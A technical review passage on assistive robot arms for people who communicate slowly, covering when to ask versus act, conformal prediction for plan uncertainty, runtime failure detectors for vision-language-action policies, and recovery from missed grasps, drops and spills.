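Suppose the planner's best guess is right with probability p. A wrong guess costs the user C_wrong seconds, and a question costs C_ask seconds every time. On average, asking saves time when

(1 − p) × C_wrong > C_ask

Suppose the planner estimates an 80% chance that the user wants the blue cup. A mistake takes 180 s to correct, with 120 s for the arm to swap the cups and 60 s for the user to type which one they meant. Acting on the guess therefore adds 0.2 × 180 = 36 s on average. An open question with a typed answer takes 60 s, so fetching the blue cup is better than asking "which cup?". Confirming "the blue cup?" with one switch takes about 5 s. Even if every "no" leads to a typed answer, the average is 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 17 s, so the arm should ask for confirmation.

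With these times, the open question is worth asking only if the guess is less than 67% likely to be right, and the confirmation only if it is less than about 96% likely to be right. For someone who scans at two words per minute, a typed correction takes five minutes, which raises the time lost to a mistake to 420 s. Acting on the 80% guess then loses 84 s on average, while the open question takes 300 s. People who communicate slowly therefore need an arm that guesses well and asks short questions.

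The rule also assumes that the arm receives the answer correctly. Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, tested gaze selection with 24 people without disabilities. When a half-second look was enough to select something, 70% of selections succeeded. If the other 30% all led to a wrong action, the average delay from a 5 s question would be 5 + 0.3 × 180 = 59 s, and guessing would be better. The true delay is lower because some failed selections would only need repeating, but a team should measure how often the arm correctly receives the user's "yes" before relying on it.

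### Injuries don't fit a rule counted in seconds

To apply the rule to a scald, a team would have to decide how many seconds of the user's time to treat as equal to one scald. Suppose it chose ten hours, or 36,000 s. If a confirmation took 5 s, the arm would stop asking once the chance of a scald fell below 1 in 7,200. If the user needed 60 s to type an answer, it would stop at 1 in 600, and if the answer took five minutes, at 1 in 120. Someone who has ten drinks a day could then be scalded about every two years, every two months or every twelve days, respectively.

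So the rule would allow the most injuries to the people who find it hardest to object. Weighting a scald more heavily would lower all three figures but leave the ratio between them unchanged. Harms that can't be undone should therefore be kept out of the calculation. The arm should wait for a "yes" before contact, however long it takes, and the team should make that "yes" as easy to give as possible.

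### Conformal prediction

The rule needs an accurate estimate of how likely the guess is to be right, and a language model's own confidence can be badly wrong. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models tend to overestimate how well they have understood vague commands unless given specific guidance. Conformal prediction corrects for this by using past cases to turn the model's confidence in each option into a list that contains the right option at a chosen rate.

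Suppose a team has 100 past requests and knows what the user meant in each. For every request, it computes a score of 1 minus the confidence the model gave to the right option, so a confidence of 0.7 gives a score of 0.3. It then sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For a 90% target, the threshold is the score in position (100 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.9, rounded up to 91. If the 91st smallest score is 0.80, the software keeps every option in which the model has a confidence of at least 0.20:

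| Request | Blue cup | Red cup | Glass | Options kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring my cup" | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Blue cup | The arm acts |
| "Bring me a drink" | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Blue cup, red cup | The arm asks |

If the new request resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions below, between or above the 100 old scores. The chance that it is no higher than the 91st-lowest old score is therefore 91/101, or 90.1%. This holds even if the model's confidence estimates are poor, but the lists then get longer and the arm asks more often.

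The guarantee fails if the requests change, for example when the user moves house or starts using shorter phrases. It also holds only on average across all requests, so the list might contain the right cup 99% of the time but the right medicine only 60% of the time. A team should calibrate risky requests separately, which requires more past cases.

### KnowNo and its successors

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to robot planning in a system called KnowNo. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The options are labelled with letters, and the probability the model assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. The robot acts if conformal prediction keeps only one option, and asks the person to choose if it keeps several.

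In an office kitchen with deliberately ambiguous requests, KnowNo planned correctly in 87% of trials, compared with 62% without help. It asked for help in 67% of trials, while a simpler method with the same planning success asked in 81%. In a multi-step task of sorting toy food by a simulated person's preferences, KnowNo asked at least once in 92% of trials.

That is a lot of questions for someone who types by gaze. With the times used above, the expected delay per kitchen request would be 0.38 × 180 = 68 s for planning without help and 0.67 × 60 + 0.13 × 180 = 64 s for KnowNo with typed answers. If the user could pick from the list in 5 s, KnowNo's delay would drop to about 27 s. KnowNo keeps the lists short, but it doesn't account for how long each user needs to answer.

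The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not the movement, and only 76% of the kitchen tasks succeeded. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 examples and suggest that a robot could collect such examples from its user at home. A gaze typist who takes 60 s per answer would need more than six and a half hours to answer 400 questions, so a caregiver or the team would have to prepare most of the examples.

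Later work mostly tries to shorten the lists. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model further with conformal prediction in mind, which shortened the lists and reduced requests for help. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) replaces the fixed score with one that adapts to the situation. *CPNav* (2026) applies the method to choosing where a robot goes next when searching for an object. *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen tasks, cites a version of KnowNo that also considers the risk of choosing the wrong action, which may matter more for an assistive arm than shorter lists.

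### When a feeding robot should ask

In *To Ask or Not To Ask* (2024), Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues weigh the user's effort directly. Their robot has six ways of skewering a piece of food. It compares a pessimistic estimate of how well the top-ranked way will work with an optimistic estimate for the second-ranked, and asks the user only if the gap between the two estimates exceeds the predicted workload of answering.

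To predict workload, the team sent questions every minute or two to people who were sometimes busy with another task. The participants were 14 people with mobility limitations, three therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 people without them. The people with limitations and the therapists together rated the workload 0.40 on average, while the people without limitations rated it 0.36, a small but statistically significant difference.

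Nineteen people then tried the robot with banana, carrot and cantaloupe. It mostly asked about the banana, which is soft and difficult to pick up. The robot's success was 26% higher than that of a robot that never asked, and its questions added 47% less workload than asking every time. Only one participant, who had multiple sclerosis, had a severe mobility limitation. This participant found all the versions easy, possibly because they already often ask people for help.

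In simulation, a robot using the workload model based on people without limitations asked about 87% of foods, and its attempts succeeded 67% of the time on average. With the model based on people with limitations and the therapists, which predicted higher workload, it asked about 33% of foods, and success fell to 34%. The figures vary a lot and come from only three simulated runs per setting, but they show how an arm that asks less to spare its user effort can serve them worse. It is better to make each question easier to answer. Participants in the 19-person study answered by voice, so its results don't show how demanding the same questions would be for someone who types by gaze.

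### Four ways to ask

| Form | Example | Effort for the user | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "Which cup would you like?" | Several words | The arm waits |
| Multiple choice | "The blue, red or white cup?" | One word or selection | The arm waits |
| Yes or no | "Shall I bring the blue cup?" | One signal | The arm waits |
| Announcement | "I'll bring the blue cup unless you stop me" | None if the guess is right | The arm acts |

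A good multiple-choice question separates the options by something people notice. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026), software picks the feature that narrows the options most, such as colour. If several features tie, it picks the one people remember best. In a test on scenes of everyday objects, the answers identified the right object 88.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% when a model worded the question freely. People also found these questions the easiest to answer. Size and material were among the hardest features to remember, so "the blue one or the red one?" is better than "the larger or the smaller one?". The participants answered online, and the test left out objects that the model failed to detect.

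A single-switch user can choose by scanning, in which the options are presented one at a time. With four equally likely options presented for 2 s each, the right one's turn ends after 5 s on average. If some options are more likely than others, presenting the most likely first shortens the average time.

An announcement suits someone who communicates slowly because a correct guess needs no answer. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with a robot waiter. The robot acted on its own understanding of an order, and customers could press one button to signal a mistake, after which the robot worked out what to change. Success rose from 21 of 38 orders to 43 of 50. Eight orders succeeded only because a customer pressed the button, so the rate without it would have been 70%, and part of the improvement must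 have come from something else, such as the different participants. Some customers didn't notice the mistake or didn't press the button, although they were standing close to the robot and able to press it.

People may also stay silent when they need something. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), participants took 2.1 minutes on average to ask for help after realising they needed it, and two never asked. With an assistive arm, the reason may be physical. If the eye tracker loses the user's eyes, the arm receives no input, just as when the user agrees by staying silent.

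An implanted click detector allows a rough comparison between requiring a "yes" and treating silence as consent. In *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface enables long-term high-performance switch scan spelling*, the participant clicked by attempting to grasp. At one setting, the detector caught 94.9% of attempts and produced 1.74 false clicks an hour. Suppose the arm has chosen the wrong action and gives the user 5 s to respond. If it acts unless it receives a click, it will go ahead in about 5% of cases because the detector misses the user's objection. If it acts only after a click, a false click will send it ahead in about 0.2% of cases. Announcing an action and proceeding unless the user objects is therefore reasonable for bringing a cup to the table, but not for the approach to the mouth.

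### A brain-robot interface for people who cannot speak

Zhang and colleagues' augmented-reality interface lets the user choose an action, then shows that choice before the robot acts. Once the user has selected an object by gaze, the headset shows the words "Place" and "Use" on either side of it. The user imagines pushing with the left arm for "Place" or pulling with the right for "Use", while a cap with 22 electrodes records brain activity. The software accepts a choice after three matching predictions in a row and displays it for five seconds. If the user looks away during that time, the robot performs the other action instead.

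The interface identified the intended action correctly 86% of the time on average in online use, but results varied widely among the healthy participants. In the oven task, three commands took 116 s, including about 46 s of robot movement. That leaves roughly 23 s per command for choosing, decoding and resetting the arm, which is much longer than it takes to say a word but shorter than it takes to type a sentence.

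Reversing the decoded action when the user looks away makes up for poor decoding, but it is risky near the body. A user who has chosen "Place" for a mug and turns to greet a visitor could cause the arm to bring the mug to their face instead. Before the system has decoded an action, looking away cancels the selection, and it would be safer if it always did so. The user would have to start again after a decoding error, but an accidental glance would no longer move the arm.

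### Learning preferences without letting them go stale

An arm that knows the user's preferences can ask fewer questions, but teaching it those preferences also takes effort. Shankar and colleagues showed ten adults with paralysis videos of a robot and collected their preferences in three ways. A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and open comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds. In the third method, participants chose between pairs of behaviours and completed about 41 of 153 comparisons within a 30-minute limit. The open comments averaged 73 words and caused little fatigue, but all participants could speak or type. Typing 73 words would take over seven minutes at ten words per minute, and entering them by scanning at two words per minute would take more than half an hour. For people who communicate this slowly, a short questionnaire is probably better.

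Software can also learn by observing the user. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) compares the physical and mental demands of tasks that a person does alone with those of tasks they hand to the robot. When a request is vague, the system proposes the most likely task as a yes-or-no question. This could work well for someone who can still do some things for themselves, but someone who does almost nothing unaided gives the software little to compare. The system also needs a camera on the user throughout the day.

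A user's preferences change as their body changes. A user with ALS may have preferred the cup on the right until turning their head that way became harder. The rules that Shankar and colleagues generate don't update automatically. The therapists who reviewed them noticed, for example, that the robot wouldn't reduce its notifications as the user grew more comfortable. Aliasghari and Nejat retrain their model on recent days only, so that old habits no longer influence it.

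Recent data can still mislead if the arm has stopped asking. If it brings the cup from the right every day and the user finds it too tiring to object, the software counts each delivery as evidence that the user prefers the right. Only choices the user made should count as evidence, and the arm should occasionally offer the alternative as a yes-or-no question. Estimates of the effort needed to answer can also become outdated. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* describes a patient who gradually lost the use of eye tracking and came to depend on a brain-computer interface, which would have changed every effort estimate in the ask-or-act rule.

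## Detecting that a learned policy is failing

A policy can miss the cup, drop it or stall even when the planner has understood the request. A failure detector is software that monitors a running policy and raises an alarm when the task is going wrong. It could detect some failures for a user who can't see the arm or signal quickly. Current detectors catch many failures in situations like those they were set up on, but in changed scenes they miss more failures or raise more false alarms. An assistive arm therefore can't depend on a detector near the user's body.

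### Why a policy gives no error message

A VLA has no built-in conditions that can fail, unlike Ding and colleagues' script, which sends the arm home when it finds no path. The VLA turns any set of images into an action chunk, even if something covers the lens, and the controller executes the chunk. If the gripper closes without grasping the cup, the next chunk may still move the empty gripper to the user's mouth.

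Some VLAs assign a probability to each piece of a movement they output, but in a test on a real arm, low probabilities predicted failure only about as well as guessing. *SAFE* (2025) tested four ways of using them as a warning and measured each by ROC-AUC, the chance, in percent, that a failed run gets a higher warning score than a successful one. Guessing gives 50, and the four methods scored between 46 and 54 on tasks held back for testing.

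### Score, threshold and alarm

Each time the robot calls the policy, the detector computes a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The alarm is useful only if the arm can still avoid the harm. Zhang and colleagues' arm calls its policy every 0.8 seconds, so an error just after one call can go unchecked until the next. At 5 cm/s, the arm moves 4 cm in that time. An and colleagues' arm, which finishes each chunk of actions before replanning, would move 12.5 cm between calls at the same speed.

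Detectors differ mainly in what they use as the score.

**Internal features.** The SAFE classifier uses the numbers in the VLA's last layer, just before they become movements. The team ran the policy many times, labelled each run as a success or a failure, and trained a very small network, g, on these features. In one version, the score after t calls is

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

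Here e is the set of features at each call, and σ maps the network's output to the range from 0 to 1. Training raises the total in failed runs and lowers it in successful ones. Computing the total takes less than a millisecond.

The labels are crude, because a run that goes wrong in its last second counts as failing from the start. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, first trained their classifier on signs of trouble in the movements, such as freezing or swinging. People then marked the moment of failure in the 15% of runs the classifier was least certain about. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, trained without these marks, requiring the highest score in a failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful one, and the scores after the sharpest rise to exceed those before it.

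**Disagreement between chunks.** Zhang and colleagues' arm leaves the last 15 movements of each chunk unused, and these overlap with the start of the next chunk. A large gap between the two versions of the overlapping movements suggests that the policy has no stable plan. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap by the distance the hand is about to cover, so a 3 cm gap scores 0.5 in a 6 cm movement and 0.1 in a 30 cm movement.

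To ignore brief changes of plan, they keep 90% of the old score at each call and add 10% of the new disagreement. This smoothing delays the alarm. If the disagreement jumps from zero to twice the threshold, the alarm comes at the seventh call, which is 5.6 seconds at Zhang and colleagues' rate. The method also doesn't work on An and colleagues' arm, which leaves no unused movements to compare.

**Novelty.** Other scores measure how unusual the current situation is. Seligmann and colleagues compute the average features, μ, over the recordings used for fine-tuning, and their covariance matrix C, which describes how the features normally vary together. The distance of the current features f from the recordings is then

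d² = (f − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μ)

A change in a feature that rarely varies adds more to d² than the same change in one that varies often. The software always starts from the same random noise, so changes in the score come from the situation rather than the noise. The method needs no failed runs, which is an advantage in care tasks, but it does need the fine-tuning data. A new tablecloth may raise the score even when the policy can handle it.

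**Combined scores.** VLA-FAIL, Seligmann and colleagues' detector, raises an alarm if either chunk disagreement or novelty is too high. FIPER, which Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) describe in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raises one only if both of its signals are high. It measures novelty by training one network to copy the outputs of another, fixed network on successful runs, because the copy becomes inaccurate in unfamiliar situations. Its other signal is the scatter among many action chunks drawn from the same images. Two tight groups of chunks, such as one passing a vase on the left and one on the right, count as little scatter because either route may be fine. Drawing many chunks is slow with a large model. In SAFE's tests, drawing ten instead of one made π0 take 1.52 times as long and π0-FAST, a related VLA, 2.21 times as long.

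A vision-language model can judge from camera images whether a task is going wrong. Park and colleagues tested an eight-billion-parameter model this way on OpenVLA in simulation. It reached a balanced accuracy of 71.2% (the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it correctly did not flag), while their own feature classifier reached 84.3%. The vision-language model took 2.3 seconds per judgment, during which an arm at 5 cm/s moves about 12 cm. The classifier took a thousandth of a second.

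A vision-language model, though slow, may still be useful for catching mistakes that the arm makes while moving smoothly. Seligmann and colleagues note that their detector can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores the instruction. For example, an arm that smoothly fetches tea instead of water produces consistent action chunks and familiar images, so the detector may not flag it. A vision-language model could check the object while the arm holds it above the table, where a two-second delay does no harm.

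### A threshold that changes during the run

Scores often rise during a perfectly good run, for instance because the SAFE classifier adds to its total at every call. A flat threshold high enough for the end of the run would miss trouble at the beginning. SAFE, FailureSpot and Park and colleagues' detector therefore use a threshold that varies with time, which they set by a form of conformal prediction. A simplified version with a target of at most 5% false alarms works like this:

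1. Collect 38 successful runs and record the score throughout each one.
2. From 19 of them, compute the average score at each moment and its usual spread.
3. In each of the other 19, find the moment when the score is furthest above that average, measured in spreads.
4. Sort these 19 values and take the one in position (19 + 1) × 0.95 = 19, the largest.
5. If it is 2.5, set the threshold at each moment to the average plus 2.5 spreads.

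Because step 3 uses the worst moment from each run, a new successful run stays below the entire line with a probability of at least 95%. A 1% target would require 99 runs in each half. The 93 normal runs in the home test plan, with at most one failure, would be enough for a target of about 2%.

Römer and colleagues also tried setting a separate threshold for each moment, so that most successful runs were below it at that moment. This doesn't guarantee that most successful runs stay below their thresholds throughout, because a run can cross one at many moments.

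Seligmann and colleagues chose a constant threshold because time-varying thresholds cause a problem when the length of a task varies. An assistive arm that waits for a "yes" before contact may wait five seconds one day and a minute the next. During the longer wait, the threshold meant for lifting the cup would apply while the arm was still waiting. A team can pause the detector's clock during these waits or set a threshold for each phase.

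Even when it holds, the guarantee limits only false alarms. A detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy it too.

### How well the detectors work

The table gives results for familiar and less familiar conditions. The studies use different measures, so comparisons are only meaningful within a row or between the two rows from Park and colleagues.

| Study | Policy and test | Measure | Familiar tasks | New tasks or changed scenes |
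|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | π0-FAST, 13 tasks on a real Franka arm | ROC-AUC | 86.8 | 64.2 (new tasks) |
| Park and colleagues, testing the SAFE classifier | π0.5, cube tasks on a real arm | Balanced accuracy | 99.2% | 79.7% (new tasks) |
| Park and colleagues, own classifier | The same | Balanced accuracy | 96.6% | 91.4% (new tasks) |
| Ma and colleagues | π0, ten simulated tasks | ROC-AUC | 86.2 | 81.8 (new tasks) |
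| Ma and colleagues | OpenVLA, the same tasks | ROC-AUC | 50.6 | 50.3 (new tasks) |
| Seligmann and colleagues | π0.5, six real tasks, then LIBERO-Plus | Area under precision-recall curve | 0.77 | 0.72 (changed scenes) |

The precision-recall area is 1 when a detector can catch every failure without a false alarm. The area also depends on how often the policy fails, so the small drop in the last row doesn't prove that VLA-FAIL tolerates changed scenes. With another VLA, X-VLA, the area was 0.94 in both settings. A detector's quality therefore depends on the policy it monitors. Ma and colleagues found that π0 tended to repeat failed grasps, π0-FAST swung about and OpenVLA got stuck. OpenVLA outputs one movement at a time, which leaves no chunks to compare and may explain why FailureSpot did no better than guessing on whole OpenVLA runs.

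SAFE compared its classifier's alarms with the moment when its researchers, watching recordings of failed runs, would have stepped in. The alarms often came earlier. With π0-FAST in simulation, the classifier caught 40% of the failures after only one step. An alarm that early must come from the starting situation rather than from a visible mistake, and it may partly reflect which tasks are hard for the policy. That is still the best time to stop, since the arm has barely moved. At FailureSpot's most accurate setting, alarms came before the average marked onset of failure, though some individual alarms may still have come late. In VLA-FAIL, novelty usually gave the earlier warning, while chunk disagreement was more accurate.

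*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the SAFE classifier on a real Franka arm with clutter, different lighting, new objects and new starting positions. It scored the classifier with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The average F1 over many threshold settings was 0.41 with π0 and 0.75 with π0-FAST. Raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73 and 0.77.

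Rerunning the policy with extra objects and reworded instructions, then using those runs to train the classifier and set its threshold, raised F1 to 0.54 and 0.81. With π0, the detector was still worse than an alarm that is always on. At a setting meant to allow 10% false alarms, the original classifier scored 0.17 with π0, which implies that it caught only about one failure in ten. The improved version caught roughly one in five. This π0 had been fine-tuned on only 20 demonstrations, and a better-trained policy might be easier to monitor. In simulation, adding every kind of change the team could think of generally did worse than using only extra objects and reworded instructions.

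### What a new home does to the guarantee

The false-alarm guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the successful runs used to set the threshold. When the SAFE team set thresholds on some tasks and tested them on others, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate in three of five benchmarks. Römer and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate between 1% and 10%, but the version of FIPER with a guaranteed threshold raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs. Their tests deliberately included changed objects and positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. They also used the same successful runs to train the novelty detector and to set the threshold, although the proof requires separate runs.

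A new home changes the light, the table, the cups and the person the camera sees, so a threshold set in the laboratory carries no guarantee there. The team has to collect new successful runs in the user's home, and again after retraining the policy, because retraining changes its internal features.

Counting false alarms is a simple way to notice that a threshold no longer fits. If the true false-alarm rate is 5% per task and the arm completes 18 tasks a day, four or more false alarms would occur on only about 1% of days. An increase in missed failures is harder to spot, because the software has no record of what it missed. The user or a caregiver needs an easy way to report afterwards that a task went wrong.

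### Alarms and missed failures per day

Suppose a user asks for 20 tasks a day, the policy fails at 10% of them, and the detector catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms in 10% of successes. On an average day, the detector catches 1.6 of the two failures and misses 0.4, or one every two to three days. It also raises 1.8 false alarms during the 18 successful tasks, so more than half of its alarms are false.

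Improving the policy raises the proportion of alarms that are false. If only 2% of tasks fail and the detector stays the same, about six in seven alarms are false. A user who has learned to expect false alarms may dismiss a real one.

The next table shows the same day with four versions of FIPER, using the rates that Römer and colleagues measured on five simulated and real tasks. The policies they tested were smaller than a VLA, and they often changed the scenes on purpose, so results should be better in a well-prepared home.

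| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms per day | One missed failure every | Average time of alarm, as a share of the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | Guaranteed, time-varying | 72% | 2.9 | 1.8 days | 47% |
| Both signals are high | Set separately at each moment | 91% | 6.3 | 5.6 days | 30% |
| Either signal is high | Constant | 93% | 10.3 | 7 days | 20% |
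| Either signal is high | Guaranteed, time-varying | 98% | 14.8 | 25 days | 8% |

### Setting the threshold when nobody can step in

Laboratory measures penalize a missed failure lightly. Seligmann and colleagues score it as if it had been detected when the run's time limit expired. At home, a time limit can end a stall, but a dropped phone stays out of reach, and a user who is alone may wait hours for help.

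The threshold should therefore depend on who is around. Suppose a false alarm delays the user by 30 seconds, and a timely alarm prevents the failure. With a caregiver in the next room, a missed failure might delay the user by three minutes. The user then loses about 3 minutes a day with the first version in the table and about 7.5 with the last, so the less sensitive detector is better. If the user is alone and a missed failure means a three-hour delay, the daily losses become about 102 and 15 minutes, and the most sensitive version is clearly better.

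But at that setting, the detector interrupts more than 80% of successful runs. Pausing at a fixed point, such as after each grasp, would be less confusing and might catch the same mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that a false alarm takes only 30 seconds. If the arm asks a question after every alarm, a single-switch user may need minutes to answer, and the same calculation would then lead to a less sensitive detector for that user, who most needs a good one. Most alarms should therefore trigger a pause and an automatic check, and the arm should ask a question only if the check fails.

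This calculation should not include injuries, and neither should the decision whether to ask. Römer and colleagues suggest the more sensitive "either signal" version where failures could endanger people. It would be sensible to use that version once the arm starts to approach the body, and a less sensitive setting while the arm is over the table. During the approach, an alarm would send the arm to its safe state for that phase. Even the most sensitive version missed 2% of failures, so the limits on speed, reach and force have to work without any alarm.

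### A successful run can still be dangerous

All these detectors learn from whether the robot completed the task. A run in which the arm delivers the cup but its elbow passes two centimetres from the user's eye counts as a success, so even a perfect detector of task failure would give no warning. If the demonstrations contained the same path, the images are familiar and the action chunks agree, so every score stays low.

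The team should therefore monitor danger separately. The keep-out zones described earlier do part of this because they depend on the arm's position, not the task's outcome. They should stay active regardless of the failure detector's score.

The team also has to exclude near misses from the runs that set the failure detector's threshold. If the 38 successful runs in the example above include three in which the forearm brushed a breathing tube, the detector will treat those movements as normal. The test log already records the worst hazard in each run, so the team can use it to find and remove those runs.

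## Recovering from missed grasps, dropped objects and spills

After an alarm stops the arm, the user still doesn't have their drink. The arm can often correct small failures by itself. In recovery research from 2025 and 2026, mostly done at tabletops, arms recovered well from missed grasps and less well when objects had fallen over. None of the tasks in these studies involved a spilled drink, so a team has to plan for a person to deal with spills.

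### The order of decisions after an alarm

The arm should first make itself safe, and the software should then check the person and the scene before anything else moves, although each of these steps is wrong in some situations.

| Step | What happens | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold or retreat | The arm goes to the safe state for that phase | Holding while a cup pours, or retreating with a tube hooked on the gripper |
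| Check the person | The arm asks whether the user is hurt | Trusting a "no" about skin without feeling, or waiting a minute for a typed answer |
| Check the scene | Software compares the camera picture with one from before the task | Sweeping the arm over the person to get a better view |
| Retry | The arm repeats the movement | After a spill or breakage, after repeated misses, or near the face without a new "yes" |
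| Try another way | The arm uses a different grasp or a different cup | When nobody has tested the alternative |
| Tell someone | A caregiver or remote operator gets a message | After every small miss, because people start ignoring the messages |

Telling someone comes last after a missed grasp but should come first after a hot spill.

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a similar sequence for robots that do tasks such as stacking rings. A vision-language model compares recent pictures with those from the start of the task. If something has fallen or jammed, the model names a correction, such as "push the stuck ring down", and a separate recovery policy has a fixed time to carry it out. The model then checks whether the task can continue. A human operator takes over if the task policy stalls although nothing has fallen or jammed, if no trained correction fits, or if the correction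 fails. After two interventions in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole next attempt. The sequence has no step for checking on a person, so a team would have to add one for an assistive arm.

### Missed grasps

A gripper that misses a cup closes completely instead of stopping at the cup's width. If the grasp succeeded, the arm's joints should also register the cup's weight after a short lift. Both checks can fail with thin objects such as straws and bank cards.

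Many policies continue the task after a missed grasp. *FoRe* (Peng, Liao et al., 2026) suggests that a policy uses the arm's position to estimate its progress. In the demonstrations, an arm in the carrying position is always holding something, so the policy continues the carrying motion even when the gripper is empty. Demonstrations also rarely show a second attempt. *RaC* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used robot dataset, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of the episodes.

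Models differ a lot in how often they recover unaided. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) reports that π0.5 recovered in 30.77% of the cases where recovery was possible. SmolVLA, the model that moves VoiceGuard's arm, recovered in 3.23%.

Peng and colleagues use separate policies to approach and grasp, to carry and place, and to retry. A controller starts the retry policy when the gripper is commanded to hold but the measured force is close to zero. It checks both conditions because the force also drops during a deliberate release. On a real arm with a vacuum gripper, π0.5's success rate rose from 48.3% to 70.0%.

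The method depends on the gripper touching the object. If the arm keeps closing its gripper beside a glass that it can't locate, the force never rises, and the controller never reaches the stage where it checks for failed grasps. A time limit can end the attempt, after which the user can choose another cup or a caregiver can move the glass.

### What a retry is worth

If tests show that an arm picks up a cup on 80% of attempts, and attempts are independent, the probability that three attempts all fail is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The arm therefore gets the cup within three attempts 99.2% of the time. Hu and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that the chance of never succeeding falls exponentially with the number of retries.

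But misses often share a cause, such as a cup that is too wide for the gripper. Suppose the grasp can never work in a tenth of scenes and works eight times out of nine in the rest. The first attempt still succeeds 0.9 × 8/9 = 80% of the time, so a test of single attempts gives the same result as before. Three attempts now succeed in only 0.9 × (1 − (1/9)³), or about 90%, of cases. Each miss makes it more likely that the scene is one of the impossible ones:

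| Misses so far | Chance that the next attempt works, if attempts are independent | The same, if a tenth of scenes are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 80% | 44% |
| 2 | 80% | 9% |
| 3 | 80% | 1% |

Repeating the grasp once is clearly worthwhile in both cases. After two misses, the arm should try something different or ask the user, because another identical attempt will probably fail and may knock the cup over. A team can find out which column is more accurate by recording first and second attempts separately during the home tests.

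Simulation results also suggest that repeated failure makes recovery harder. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,178 failures that robot policies had produced on their own and tested six models on them. On one group of tasks, average success was 38.3% before the failure and 5.0% after it. The researchers suggest that repeated unsuccessful attempts put the robot in increasingly unfamiliar situations.

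### Dropped objects

The arm can best prevent a drop while the object is still slipping, because it can then lower the object to the table. Park and colleagues give the example of a slight grasping error that ends in a dropped dish. Once the object has fallen, the arm can detect the loss from the force reading but needs a camera to find the object.

If the object lands on the table, the arm may be able to pick it up, depending on how it landed. In the *LIBERO-RECOVER* tests, the highest success rate was 57% when the robot only had to repeat an action, 35% when it first had to put the object right, and 12% when something else blocked the task. Many of the results for blocked tasks were zero.

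*FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained robots in simulation to reset particular objects. The robot reset a coffee machine's lid in 84% of trials but a coffee pod in only 24%, because it had to grip the toppled pod, turn it and stand it upright. A fallen cup poses much the same problem.

Many dropped objects end up on the floor. The Jaco arm can reach 90 cm, so if its base is 50 cm above the floor, it can touch the floor at most about 75 cm (√(90² − 50²)) from the point directly below the base. The real range is smaller because the gripper needs room to point downwards, and the wheels, the seat and the user's legs are in the way. A bottle that rolls under the chair or to its far side is out of reach. The user may be able to fold the arm and drive the chair closer, if they can see the object well enough to avoid running over it. A mobile manipulator has a better chance of reaching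 the object because it can drive around the chair.

The arm should leave broken glass and anything the user would swallow to a person. If something heavy has fallen on a foot the user cannot feel, someone also has to look at the foot. The phone should be on a cord or a fixed mount, and the arm should have its own way to contact a caregiver in case the phone falls.

### Spills

*Robot Pouring* (2025) points out that a robot can more easily detect a spill than measure how much has spilled. A camera may miss clear water on dark trousers. A force sensor can help, since losing 100 ml of water makes a cup about 1 newton lighter, but the cup also gets lighter when the user drinks from it. The software therefore has to consider what was happening to the cup when it lost weight.

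After a spill, the arm can turn the cup upright, move it away from the user and call someone, but it can't take off wet clothes, cool the skin or dry the seat.

With a hot drink, the delay can cause injury. *Modeling Skin Injury from Hot Spills on Clothing* (Log, 2017) calculates what happens when hot liquid soaks into clothing on a person's lap. The cloth cools the liquid slightly but holds it against the skin, which prolongs the heating. The smallest spill, which only just wets the cloth, burns the deeper layer of skin if the liquid is hotter than about 80 to 85 °C. Larger spills cause more severe burns at lower temperatures.

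Someone without feeling in their legs may not notice a hot spill or the burn it causes. *Preventable Burn Injury in a Person With Paraparesis Leading to Amputation* (Vasudeva and Seth, 2025) describes a man with a spinal cord injury whose leg touched a hot motorcycle exhaust. He didn't feel the burn, which became infected, and he eventually lost part of the leg. This was a contact burn rather than a scald, but a user who can't feel a scald could also say "I'm fine" while injured. After a hot spill, the system should therefore call for help without waiting for an answer, and whoever comes should check the user's skin. If nobody can come within a few minutes, the system should call the emergency services.

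A spill can also reach the wheelchair's joystick or control box, which none of the recovery studies tested. The user should stop driving, since a wet joystick could stop working or send commands that nobody gave, and a person should dry and check the controls before the chair moves again. Switching the chair off could make an arm that runs on its battery fall, and a ventilator might depend on the same battery. When the team installs the arm, it should find out what shares the power supply and write down what a visitor should do after a spill.

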